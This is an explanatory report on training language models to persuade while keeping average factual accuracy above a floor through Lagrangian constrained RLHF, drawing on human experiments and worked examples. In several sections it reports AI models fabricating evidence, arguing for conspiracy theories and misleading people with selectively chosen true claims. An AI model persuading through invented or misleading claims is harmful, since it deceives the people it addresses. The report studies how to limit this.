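# Training persuasive language models under a factuality floor with Lagrangian constrained RLHF

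## The problem of training a model to persuade while keeping it accurate

Developers can fine-tune a language model to change people's minds, for instance to win support for a policy or persuade a patient to accept a treatment. Such training usually rewards the model for changing opinions, whether or not its claims are true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that methods which made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One proposed remedy, taken from constrained optimisation, is to set a minimum level of accuracy in advance and train the model to be as persuasive as possible while meeting it. A weight on accuracy, called the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the model is below the minimum and falls while it is above.

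### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, called a policy in reinforcement learning. Training scores the policy's responses and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

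In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores go back to human judgements. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model then learns to give each response a number R, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which response people will pick. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use the common Bradley–Terry form:

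P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(y₁) − R(y₂))))

A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% prefer y₁. The formula depends only on gaps, so a learned reward has no natural unit, which makes it awkward to add to a second score.

A reward model is only a rough guide, and it is least reliable on text unlike its training data. RLHF therefore adds a KL penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the policy's responses, where π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes the objective as expected reward minus β times this divergence. A response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to the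 average. With β at 0.05, its penalty is about 0.12 units of reward.

The KL penalty partly protects accuracy by keeping the policy close to an accurate reference model. But it penalizes a shift towards better-chosen true arguments as much as an equally large shift towards invented ones, and no value of its coefficient β corresponds to a stated level of accuracy.

### Scoring persuasion

The usual persuasion reward is belief shift, which is the listener's belief after the exchange minus their belief before it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, have a simulated listener report the probability it gives to the persuader's preferred conclusion. If that probability goes from 0.50 to 0.62, the score is 0.12.

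Subtracting the listener's starting belief keeps the persuader from scoring highly just because the listener already agreed. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* and reward each turn for the change in belief. After each reply, they ask the simulated listener three yes/no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before, and subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The belief is the average of these differences, and the reward is half its change since the last turn. Over a conversation, the intermediate values cancel and the rewards sum to half the difference between final and initial belief, so length alone doesn't increase the total. None of the three questions is about whether the persuader told the truth.

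*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory in which a sender chooses what information to reveal to a rational receiver. The reward is the sender's payoff from the receiver's final stance, minus the payoff the sender would have received under the receiver's prior belief. The theory assumes that the receiver knows how the sender selects its signals and updates by Bayes' rule, but in training a language model plays the receiver. The reward has no term for accuracy.

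Experiments on people tend to need a different measure. Hackenburg and colleagues compare the average opinion of people who talked to the model with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This is a sound way to estimate an effect, but it gives one number for a group, and training needs a score for each response or conversation. To get such scores, they built a reward model that predicts belief change at each turn. They used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies, but did not use it to update a policy.

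Simulated listeners can supply, at low cost, the very large number of scores that reinforcement learning needs, but it is much less certain that they respond as people do. Training on their scores is strictly no longer reinforcement learning from human feedback, though the optimisation is the same. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and the reviews supported the simulated receiver's changes of mind as reasonable in direction and size. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) applies a harder test, comparing models' judgements with records of whether arguments had persuaded people, and finds only slight agreement for every model. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Training against such a listener could well reward the appearance of evidence more than a human audience would.

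### Scoring accuracy

Most automatic fact-checking of long responses follows one recipe: break the response into small separate claims, retrieve evidence for each, and have a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) names FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore as tools of this kind, and warns that they are too slow to supply rewards while training is under way. The accuracy score is then a simple average, as in the formula that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives for a reward based on VeriScore:

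a(x, y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y

A response with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.90 when factuality is measured as the fraction of claims supported. *Only Say What You Know* contrasts this measure with a binary reward that penalises any factual inconsistency, under which the same response fails.

Small choices in how to compute the average can change it a good deal. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and counts only the supported ones. A true claim that nobody can check then lowers the score as much as a false one. If a response makes no factual claims, the average is zero divided by zero. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by adding a small constant to the denominator, so the response scores 0. That convention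 is odd for a persuasive model, because an honest appeal to values would count as wholly inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. On a subset of claims, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across their studies, the mean rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50. Whether these conversations would meet a floor of 0.80 on a 0-to-1 scale therefore depends on how accuracy is defined. They would pass if it is the share of claims rated above 50, but fail if it is the average rating.

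### The formal problem

Write r(x, y) for the persuasion reward, a(x, y) for the accuracy score and F for the factuality floor, the lowest acceptable average accuracy. The problem is then:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

subject to: E[a(x, y)] ≥ F

E is the average over the training prompts and the policy's responses to them. The floor therefore applies to the average, and single responses can fall below it. If F is 0.90, a policy could satisfy the constraint by giving fully accurate responses 90% of the time and wholly false ones the other 10%. A stricter version would require a(x, y) ≥ F for every response. Dai and colleagues first state their own constraint, on harmful text, in that strict form, then replace it with an average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee anything about all possible responses.

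This problem is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a threshold that the policy's expected total cost must not exceed. For a persuasive language model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text. The cost of a finished response can be 1 − a(x, y), with a threshold of 1 − F.

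The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ (E[a(x, y)] − F), with λ ≥ 0

Here π is the policy, π₀ the reference model, r the persuasion reward, β the strength of the KL penalty, a the accuracy score, F the floor and λ the Lagrange multiplier. The solution is the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize L for each policy. If average accuracy is below F, the bracket is negative and increasing λ lowers L without limit, which rules that policy out. If average accuracy is above F, L is smallest at λ = 0, and the accuracy term disappears.

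In practice training alternates between the two. It improves the policy for the current λ, measures the average accuracy â on a fresh batch of responses, and updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (F − â))

where α is the multiplier step size. Suppose F is 0.90 and α is 0.5. A batch with accuracy 0.82 raises λ by 0.04, and a batch at 0.94 lowers it by 0.02. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses an update of this form, but to train a detector of false statements and not a model that persuades anyone.

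### A weight, a rule or a level

Developers can combine persuasion and accuracy in simpler ways, and a small example shows the differences. In this example, which ignores the KL penalty, a persuader has two possible messages. Message A shifts belief by 0.30 and has an accuracy of 0.80. Message B shifts belief by 0.22 and has an accuracy of 0.95.

A fixed weighted sum rewards r + w·a, where the developer chooses the weight w before training. B beats A once w exceeds 0.08 / 0.15, or about 0.53. At a weight of 0.5 the trained policy sends A and at 0.6 it sends B, and nobody could tell in advance which side of the line a given weight falls on without knowing what the messages can achieve. In a real run that knowledge comes from trying several weights. The experiments in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles at six different penalties, from 0 to 20. The right weight also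 depends on the scale of the reward, so a new reward model can call for a new search. (Many papers use the letter λ for a weight of this fixed kind, including *Honesty over Accuracy* and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*.)

With a hard filter, the developer sets a rule such as "Send nothing with an accuracy below 0.90", which blocks A every time and leaves B, for a belief shift of 0.22. *Conformal Factuality Control* filters individual claims, scoring each one in a finished answer and keeping those that pass a threshold calibrated on labelled examples. A filter can also act on training data. For fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues kept only the practice conversations in which an automatic judge found no misaligned strategy. A filter on outputs has the advantage of applying to each response separately, but it does not change the policy. If persuasion training has taught the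 model to rely on weak claims, the filter has to remove more and more, and an argument without its central claim may not persuade or even make sense.

With a floor and an adaptive weight, the developer sets the minimum average accuracy, F, and training adjusts the weight to meet it. At F = 0.90, the best policy in the example sends B two-thirds of the time and A one-third. Average accuracy is then 0.90, and the average belief shift is about 0.25, higher than the filter allows, because the floor permits some use of A. The multiplier that supports this mixture is again about 0.53, but the developer doesn't have to guess it.

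The developer still has to decide how much persuasion to give up for accuracy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a run with an adaptive multiplier on harm, in which loosening the threshold made the model more helpful and less harmless. It used a threshold of 1.495, on the arbitrary scale of a learned cost model. A factuality floor is easier to interpret because its unit is the share of claims that evidence supports, provided the fact-checker is reliable. With this method, the developer also has to set α, β and the starting value of λ by hand.

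### The search for a direct test

In October 2026, five arXiv searches for work from 2025 onward and one wider web search turned up no published example of persuasion training that used an adaptive multiplier on factuality. The searches did not cover papers from before 2025 or work on advertising copy, so an older or commercial example may exist.

The closest work is by Wei and colleagues, who define aligned persuasion as the largest belief shift that keeps an alignment score at or above a level L₀, which is effectively a floor. In training, however, they subtract a fixed penalty of 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that appears in a conversation, and these strategies include threats and social punishment as well as false information. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026) aim to make a telemarketing model both persuasive and faithful to the facts. Their reward is a fixed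 weighted sum of four terms, none of which is an accuracy score in the sense used here.

The evidence on the method is therefore indirect and of four kinds. Experiments on people measure how accuracy changes as persuasion rises, but without a floor. Theory describes the best policy under a floor and the conditions in which an adaptive multiplier can find it. Training runs with constrained RLHF use the multiplier, but for other objectives, such as the limit on harmful responses in Dai and colleagues' work. Persuasion training against simulated listeners is closest to the intended task, but it uses fixed penalties or none.

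## Experiments on people show accuracy falling as persuasion rises

The main evidence that increasing persuasiveness can make a model less accurate comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments had 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, the participant talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The results show how each method of making a model more persuasive affects its accuracy, and they give some clues about why.

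### How the researchers measured belief and accuracy

Each participant rated their agreement with a political stance on three scales from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then exchanged 2 to 10 turns of text with a model. The model was instructed to argue for the stance using one of eight approaches, such as storytelling, moral reframing or supplying a lot of information. Afterwards the participant rated the stance again. Persuasive effects are differences from the control group in percentage points, adjusted for initial ratings. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points.

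GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) extracted claims from each message, and the model with web search rated them. The study counts a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that measure 81% of claims were accurate, and the mean score was 77. The correlation of 0.84 with professional fact-checkers is for the average score of each message. It comes from 198 messages that two fact-checkers rated, all written by a single version of GPT-4o. A floor on average accuracy needs this kind of agreement, but the result is weaker evidence that the checker would work on a model that training had pushed towards claims that are hard to check.

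### Two methods of persuasion post-training

Post-training is any training done after a model has learned from a large body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to make models more persuasive, separately and together.

Supervised fine-tuning trained models to imitate the persuader in 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses.

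The other method used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations, to choose among candidate replies. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidates (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect on belief. This re-ranking left the persuading model's weights unchanged. In the combined condition, a supervised fine-tuned model wrote the candidates. No condition used reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show directly what happens when a policy is trained to maximize a persuasion reward.

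A factuality floor would act differently on re-ranking than on training. Picking the best of 12 candidates can make any given reply at most 12 times as likely, so a fabrication that the model produces once in a thousand replies would appear at most 12 times in a thousand. Developers could add a floor by choosing the candidate with the highest r + λa, where r is the persuasion score and a is the accuracy score, and raising λ between batches until average accuracy reached the floor, F. This would leave the model's weights unchanged, but someone would have to fact-check all 12 candidates before the listener got a reply, and the method would fail whenever all 12 were inaccurate.

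Reinforcement learning has no such cap. The KL penalty discourages drift, but with enough reward, training can make a rare fabrication common. It can also teach the model accurate arguments that it rarely produced before. The loss of accuracy from re-ranking therefore probably underestimates the loss from reinforcement learning on the same reward. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise consider the gain in persuasion a likely lower bound, because the reward model only chose among replies to the same prompt.

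### Where accuracy fell and where it rose

The table gives four comparisons from the study, all in percentage points. Llama 3.1 is a family of open models from Meta, and the researchers used the versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking by the reward model (Llama 3.1, both sizes) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
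| Supervised fine-tuning (Llama 3.1, both sizes) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o against its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Re-ranking increased the Llama models' persuasive effect by about a third from 7.3 points, with a fairly small loss of accuracy. It added only 0.63 points on average for proprietary models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose between.

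Prompting caused larger drops in accuracy. The most persuasive of the eight prompting approaches was to request many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.34 points under a basic prompt to 10.60. The models evidently produced more facts in response, but a smaller share of their claims were accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

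To estimate the effect of using every method at once, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. These had an effect of 15.9 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, while the average conversation overall contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore had about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones each, compared with about 5 and 1 in the average conversation. A floor of 0.80 on the share of accurate claims would reject these conversations and accept the average one, even though the average one contained far fewer accurate claims.

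The result for supervised fine-tuning doesn't fit a simple tradeoff. It raised accuracy by 4.89 points and left persuasion about where it was. Model size doesn't fit either: among models that the researchers had tuned in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. (This pattern broke down among the proprietary models. In one experiment more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.)

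A model has to trade accuracy for persuasiveness only when it can no longer improve both. The Llama models had evidently not reached that point, so they could become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. They may have learned to be more accurate from the conversations they imitated, some of which came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the small Llama model. The experiment had no condition that would isolate this effect.

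The two methods also seem to combine well, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant interaction between their effects on persuasion. If their effects on accuracy are also additive, a Llama model with both would be more persuasive than one with neither and about 2.7 points more accurate. For a model in this position, a moderate floor might not reduce persuasion at all, and the multiplier could fall back to zero once training had achieved the accuracy gains that don't reduce persuasion.

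### Why more persuasive models make more false claims

The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests a possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*, its summary of the study. As a model adds claims, it may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. False claims would then be a by-product of making more claims, and need not be more persuasive than true ones. The institute leaves testing this explanation to future research.

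The rival explanation is that false claims persuade better than true ones, so some models are more persuasive partly because they are less accurate. A model that can invent evidence is not limited to what exists, so it can supply whatever the listener would find most convincing.

The 2025 study has two pieces of evidence against the rival explanation. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the researchers could easily have missed a real advantage. Across all conditions, they also found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive.

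Better evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Limiting them to the length and speed of human messages cut this to about 12 and reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, making them about as persuasive as debaters who had received coaching. Because participants were assigned at random, the restriction caused the drop in persuasion, but it changed the length and timing of messages as well as the number of claims.

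Across 13 conditions in those experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This difference suggests that true claims were not the only ones that persuaded people. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion. People also didn't seem to notice the inaccuracy, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

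On political issues, false claims probably persuade about as well as true ones. A persuasion reward is therefore unlikely to favour the truth on its own, because listeners' reactions contain almost no signal about accuracy.

The idea that models run out of facts is less well supported. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy varied widely between models. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, even though coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation. Making many claims therefore doesn't force accuracy down to any particular level, at least at the volumes in these experiments. How developers train their models probably matters too.

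### What the two explanations predict for a floor

If false claims are a by-product of making more claims, a factuality floor reduces persuasion only by reducing the number of claims, and a rough calculation suggests that the loss of persuasion is small. The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 study had 22.5 claims, of which about 15.75 were accurate. The model could reach a floor of 0.90 just by leaving out 5 false claims, since 15.75 / 17.5 = 0.90.

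Across the eight prompting approaches, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The 2026 restriction on message length and speed gives a lower estimate of about 0.17 points per claim (4.2 points for 25 claims). At these rates, dropping 5 claims would reduce persuasion by 0.8 to 1.5 points out of 15.9.

The same assumptions give a value for the multiplier. At the best policy under a floor, λ equals the persuasion lost for each unit of extra accuracy. Write A for the number of accurate claims and c for the persuasion that each claim adds. A model that just meets the floor makes A / F claims, so its persuasive effect from claims is cA / F. The rate at which this falls as F rises is:

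λ = cA / F²

When belief is measured from 0 to 1, c is between 0.0017 and 0.003, and λ at a floor of 0.90 is between about 0.03 and 0.06. In the earlier example with two messages, λ was about 0.53.

These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if the model can identify which of its claims are false, and if the association between claims and persuasion is causal and the same for every claim. The loss of persuasion should be larger on issues where few facts support the persuader's side and smaller for a model that can look things up. The model could also meet the factuality floor by keeping its false claims and adding true ones, which would not reduce persuasion.

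If false claims persuade better than true ones, the floor removes the model's most persuasive claims. Persuasion would then fall by more than expected from the drop in the number of claims, λ would settle at a higher value, and the policy would gain more from false claims that the fact-checker misses. Training at several floors and comparing the fall in persuasion with the fall in the number of claims would help distinguish the two explanations.

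The evidence so far favours a smaller loss of persuasiveness under a factuality floor, but it comes from policy issues such as tax or immigration. Most policy stances are not simply true or false, and there are usually facts to cite on either side. A persuader defending a false conclusion may have far fewer facts to cite.

### Telling a persuader to use only accurate claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested true and false conclusions separately. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, at random. In the first three studies, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so a model that argued against one was nearly always defending a true conclusion.

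Those three studies used GPT-4o. One removed the model's safeguards and another used the standard version, and the prompts in both allowed the model to invent evidence. The remaining study also used the standard version, but its prompt instead told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the change in belief in the theory on a scale from 0 to 100, the mean accuracy of the claims that supported the model's side, and the share of those claims that were false (an accuracy score below 40).

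| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6; accuracy 65.0; 26.5% false | −12.1; accuracy 77.2; 11.8% false |
| Standard | +11.9; accuracy 67.5; 22.8% false | −12.9; accuracy 87.0; 4.5% false |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | +4.6; accuracy 85.6; 5.9% false | −11.0; accuracy 89.9; 4.0% false |

The instruction raised accuracy to a similar level whether the model argued for or against a theory. It reduced persuasion almost entirely when the model argued for false conclusions, where the effect dropped by roughly two-thirds. When the model argued against a theory, the standard version was already accurate, which left little room for improvement. The version without safeguards is a more informative comparison. Accuracy was 13 points higher with the instruction than in that version, and the persuasive effect was not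 significantly different.

Part of the drop for false conclusions came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was told to argue for a theory but did not. In many of these, it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points across that 15%. Persuasion training would penalise this behaviour, because moving the listener the wrong way earns a negative reward, so the remaining conversations are a better guide to a trained persuader. In these, the model kept 64% of the effect that the standard version had without the instruction. Requiring accurate claims may therefore reduce the persuasive effect by about a third when the conclusion is false.

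It's unclear why the effect shrank. True facts that support a false theory are scarce, and the model may have run out of them early, or the invented evidence may have produced much of the persuasion. But a later analysis by Costello and colleagues fits neither explanation well. Among the standard version's conversations in favour of a theory, the most accurate quarter still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all of them. Accurate claims can evidently mislead people effectively when a model selects them for that purpose. The instruction may also have made the model argue more cautiously, which would reduce persuasion regardless of how accurate each claim was.

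The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited participants separately for each study, and those in the study with the accuracy instruction were about 11 years younger on average than those in the other two. The researchers did not preregister that study and describe its results as exploratory. An instruction also differs from a floor because it sets no minimum accuracy and triggers no adjustment when the model falls short. Still, the result gives a sense of what a floor would allow. With the instruction, the model that argued for conspiracy theories averaged 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy, so it would have passed a floor of 0.85 on mean accuracy even though nearly all of its conclusions were false.

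The last of the four studies used newer models from four developers and again allowed them to invent evidence. When they argued for a theory, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude nevertheless raised belief the most, by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for Grok and 16.1 for Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the ranking does not support the idea that more fabrication means more persuasion.

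GPT-5.2 was the exception. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and when it was instructed to raise belief in the theories, belief fell by 14.0 points. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations.

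## What theory says about the best policy under a factuality floor

The experiments on people had no factuality floor, but theory can describe what a model trained under one would do. With the KL penalty, the best policy has a simple formula. Under that formula, a floor on average factuality makes inaccurate responses rarer but does not make any of them impossible.

### The best policy for a given multiplier

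Take λ as fixed for now and consider a single prompt x. Define the policy

π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) + λ a(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference model, r the persuasion reward, a the accuracy score and β the strength of the KL penalty. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive a formula of this form for RLHF with safety constraints.

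It takes only a few lines to show that no other policy does better. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r + λa = β log(π_λ / π₀) + β log Z. For this prompt, the Lagrangian (leaving out the constant λF) is the average of r + λa under the policy π, minus β KL(π ‖ π₀). Substituting for r + λa turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_λ and negative otherwise, so π_λ is the only maximum.

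The formula multiplies the reference model's odds between any two responses by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their scores on r + λa. If one response scores 0.1 higher than the other and β is 0.2, its relative odds go up by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. A higher λ gives accuracy more influence on the gap. But any response the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability, however false it is.

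Because the exponential splits into a persuasion factor and an accuracy factor, the order of training doesn't matter in theory. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that a developer can align a model to the reward first, then align the result to the constraint with weight λ, and reach the same policy as training on both together. A developer could therefore add a factuality floor to a model that is already persuasive, though accurate responses may by then be too rare to find easily during training.

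(The formula covers one response to one prompt. In a conversation the persuader doesn't control the listener's replies, so the exponent has to use an expected value over the later turns.)

### An example with three types of response

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with three equally likely types of message. Cautious messages have a persuasion of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.95, firm messages 0.5 and 0.85, and exaggerated messages 0.8 and 0.60. Let β be 0.2.

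Without a floor, the exponents r / β are 1, 2.5 and 4, and their exponentials are 2.7, 12.2 and 54.6. Dividing each exponential by the total of 69.5 gives 3.9% cautious, 17.5% firm and 78.6% exaggerated messages. Average accuracy is 0.66 and average persuasion is 0.72.

A floor of 0.80 requires a λ of about 1.58. The combined scores r + λa are then 1.70, 1.85 and 1.75, so firm messages score highest, and the shares become 23.3%, 47.4% and 29.3%. These shares meet the floor, since 0.233 × 0.95 + 0.474 × 0.85 + 0.293 × 0.60 ≈ 0.80. The table gives the results for several floors.

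| Floor | λ | Average accuracy | Average persuasion | Share exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 79% |
| 0.70 on the average | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 63% |
| 0.80 on the average | 1.58 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 29% |
| 0.90 on the average | 3.55 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 2% |
| 0.80 on every response | none needed | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0% |

The reference model in this example has an average accuracy of exactly 0.80 and an average persuasion of 0.50. A floor of 0.80 therefore only requires that persuasion training not reduce average accuracy, yet it cuts the gain in persuasion from 0.22 to 0.02. The example is deliberately extreme, since the most persuasive messages are also the least accurate. The experiments on political issues suggest a much milder conflict.

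### When the floor binds and what λ measures

At the best policy, λ and the accuracy above the floor satisfy a condition that optimisation theory calls complementary slackness:

λ (E[a] − F) = 0

Either λ is zero or average accuracy equals the floor exactly. In the example, any floor below 0.66 leaves λ at zero, because training for persuasion alone already meets it. A higher floor binds, and the best policy meets it exactly because further accuracy would lower the objective.

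When the floor binds, raising it by a small amount lowers the best achievable value of the objective by λ times that amount. In the example, raising the floor from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers persuasion from 0.518 to 0.502 and slightly increases the KL penalty, for a total loss of 0.0164. Over the same interval, λ rises from 1.58 to 1.70, with an average of 1.64, and multiplying that average by the 0.01 increase in the floor gives the same loss.

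λ measures how fast persuasion minus the KL penalty falls as the floor rises, and persuasion alone can fall faster. Raising the floor from 0.66, where it starts to bind, to 0.70 lowers persuasion by about 0.059. But it also brings the policy closer to the reference model, which reduces the KL penalty by 0.046, so λ only reaches 0.56. A small λ during training therefore doesn't show that the floor has barely affected persuasion. The earlier estimate of 0.03 to 0.06 from the experiments on people left out the KL penalty, so it covers persuasion alone.

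There is also a limit on how large the best λ can be. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* uses a standard bound, which for a factuality floor becomes:

λ ≤ (best objective without a floor − objective of policy π̄) / (accuracy of π̄ − F)

Here π̄ can be any policy whose accuracy is above the floor. A policy that sends only cautious messages has an objective of −0.02 after the KL penalty, and its accuracy is 0.15 above a floor of 0.80. The bound is then (0.63 + 0.02) / 0.15, or about 4.3, compared with the true value of 1.58.

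As the floor approaches the highest accuracy any policy can reach, the bound loosens and the multiplier λ rises steeply, to about 7.4 at a floor of 0.94. Above 0.95, no policy in the example meets the floor, and an adaptive multiplier would keep rising throughout training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, suggest treating a multiplier that keeps growing as a sign that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

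### A floor on the average and a floor on every response

In the example, 29% of messages have an accuracy of 0.60 even though the floor requires an average of 0.80. Applying the same floor to each response would rule out those messages.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) compares requirements on an average with requirements on every output. The goal is to find the distribution over texts that satisfies a set of requirements while staying as close as possible to an existing language model. In one example, every text must be about sports, and half of the texts must mention a female character. A requirement on an average reweights the model's outputs exponentially, as in the formula for π_λ, while a requirement on every output gives zero probability to texts that fail and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

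This result carries over to persuasion training, because maximising persuasion minus the KL penalty amounts to staying as close as possible to the policy that training would reach without a floor. With a floor of 0.80 on every response, the best policy is that unconstrained policy without the exaggerated messages. Cautious and firm messages keep their relative odds, so they make up 18% and 82% of the total. Average persuasion is 0.45 and average accuracy is 0.87.

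At equal accuracy, the stricter rule on every response is more persuasive here than a floor on the average. An average floor of 0.87 gives a persuasion of only 0.40 and leaves 9% of messages exaggerated. The rule on every response improves both figures because it moves the policy much further from the reference model, with a KL penalty of 0.12 instead of 0.03. Whether that extra distance matters depends on what else the KL penalty protects, such as fluency or resistance to flaws in the persuasion reward.

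Developers could also get the stricter policy without further training by putting a hard filter on the model trained only to persuade. In the example, the model would write about 4.7 drafts for every message sent.

An intermediate option is to set a floor on the share of messages that pass an accuracy threshold. If 95% of messages must have an accuracy of at least 0.80, the best policy in the example sends 5% exaggerated messages and has a persuasion of 0.46. A single multiplier can enforce this floor because the share is still an average, taken over scores of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Unlike a floor on mean accuracy, it directly limits how often a listener receives a poor message.

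The average also runs over prompts. With one λ for all of them, the inaccuracy the floor allows tends to concentrate on the topics where it adds most to persuasion. In Costello and colleagues' studies, requiring accuracy reduced persuasion more for false conclusions than for true ones. A model trained on both could offset inaccurate arguments for false conclusions with accurate arguments for true ones. A separate floor for each prompt, which some training runs use, would prevent this but require a multiplier for each prompt.

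### When a fixed weight gives the same result

If a developer already knew that the right λ was 1.58, ordinary training with that fixed weight on accuracy would have the same best policy as training with an adaptive multiplier.

The reason is strong duality. Write D(λ) for the highest value of the Lagrangian at a given λ. Using the formula for π_λ, Huang and colleagues show that it equals

D(λ) = β · E over prompts of log( E over π₀ of exp((r + λ(a − F)) / β) )

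The function D is convex, so following its slope downward leads to its minimum. If at least one policy has an accuracy strictly above the floor, that minimum equals the best objective achievable under the floor. In the example, both are 0.509. The best fixed weight is the λ at the minimum. Because π_λ is the only maximizer for each λ, training with that weight must lead to the constrained optimum. Developers can estimate this λ in advance from a sample of the reference model's responses.

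In this idealised setting, the adaptive method doesn't reach a better policy than the right fixed weight does. Its advantage, which can be large, is that it finds the weight during training. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average close to 50%, and the six largest took it to 75% or higher. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, 15 reached the target. The classifier at the target was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest.

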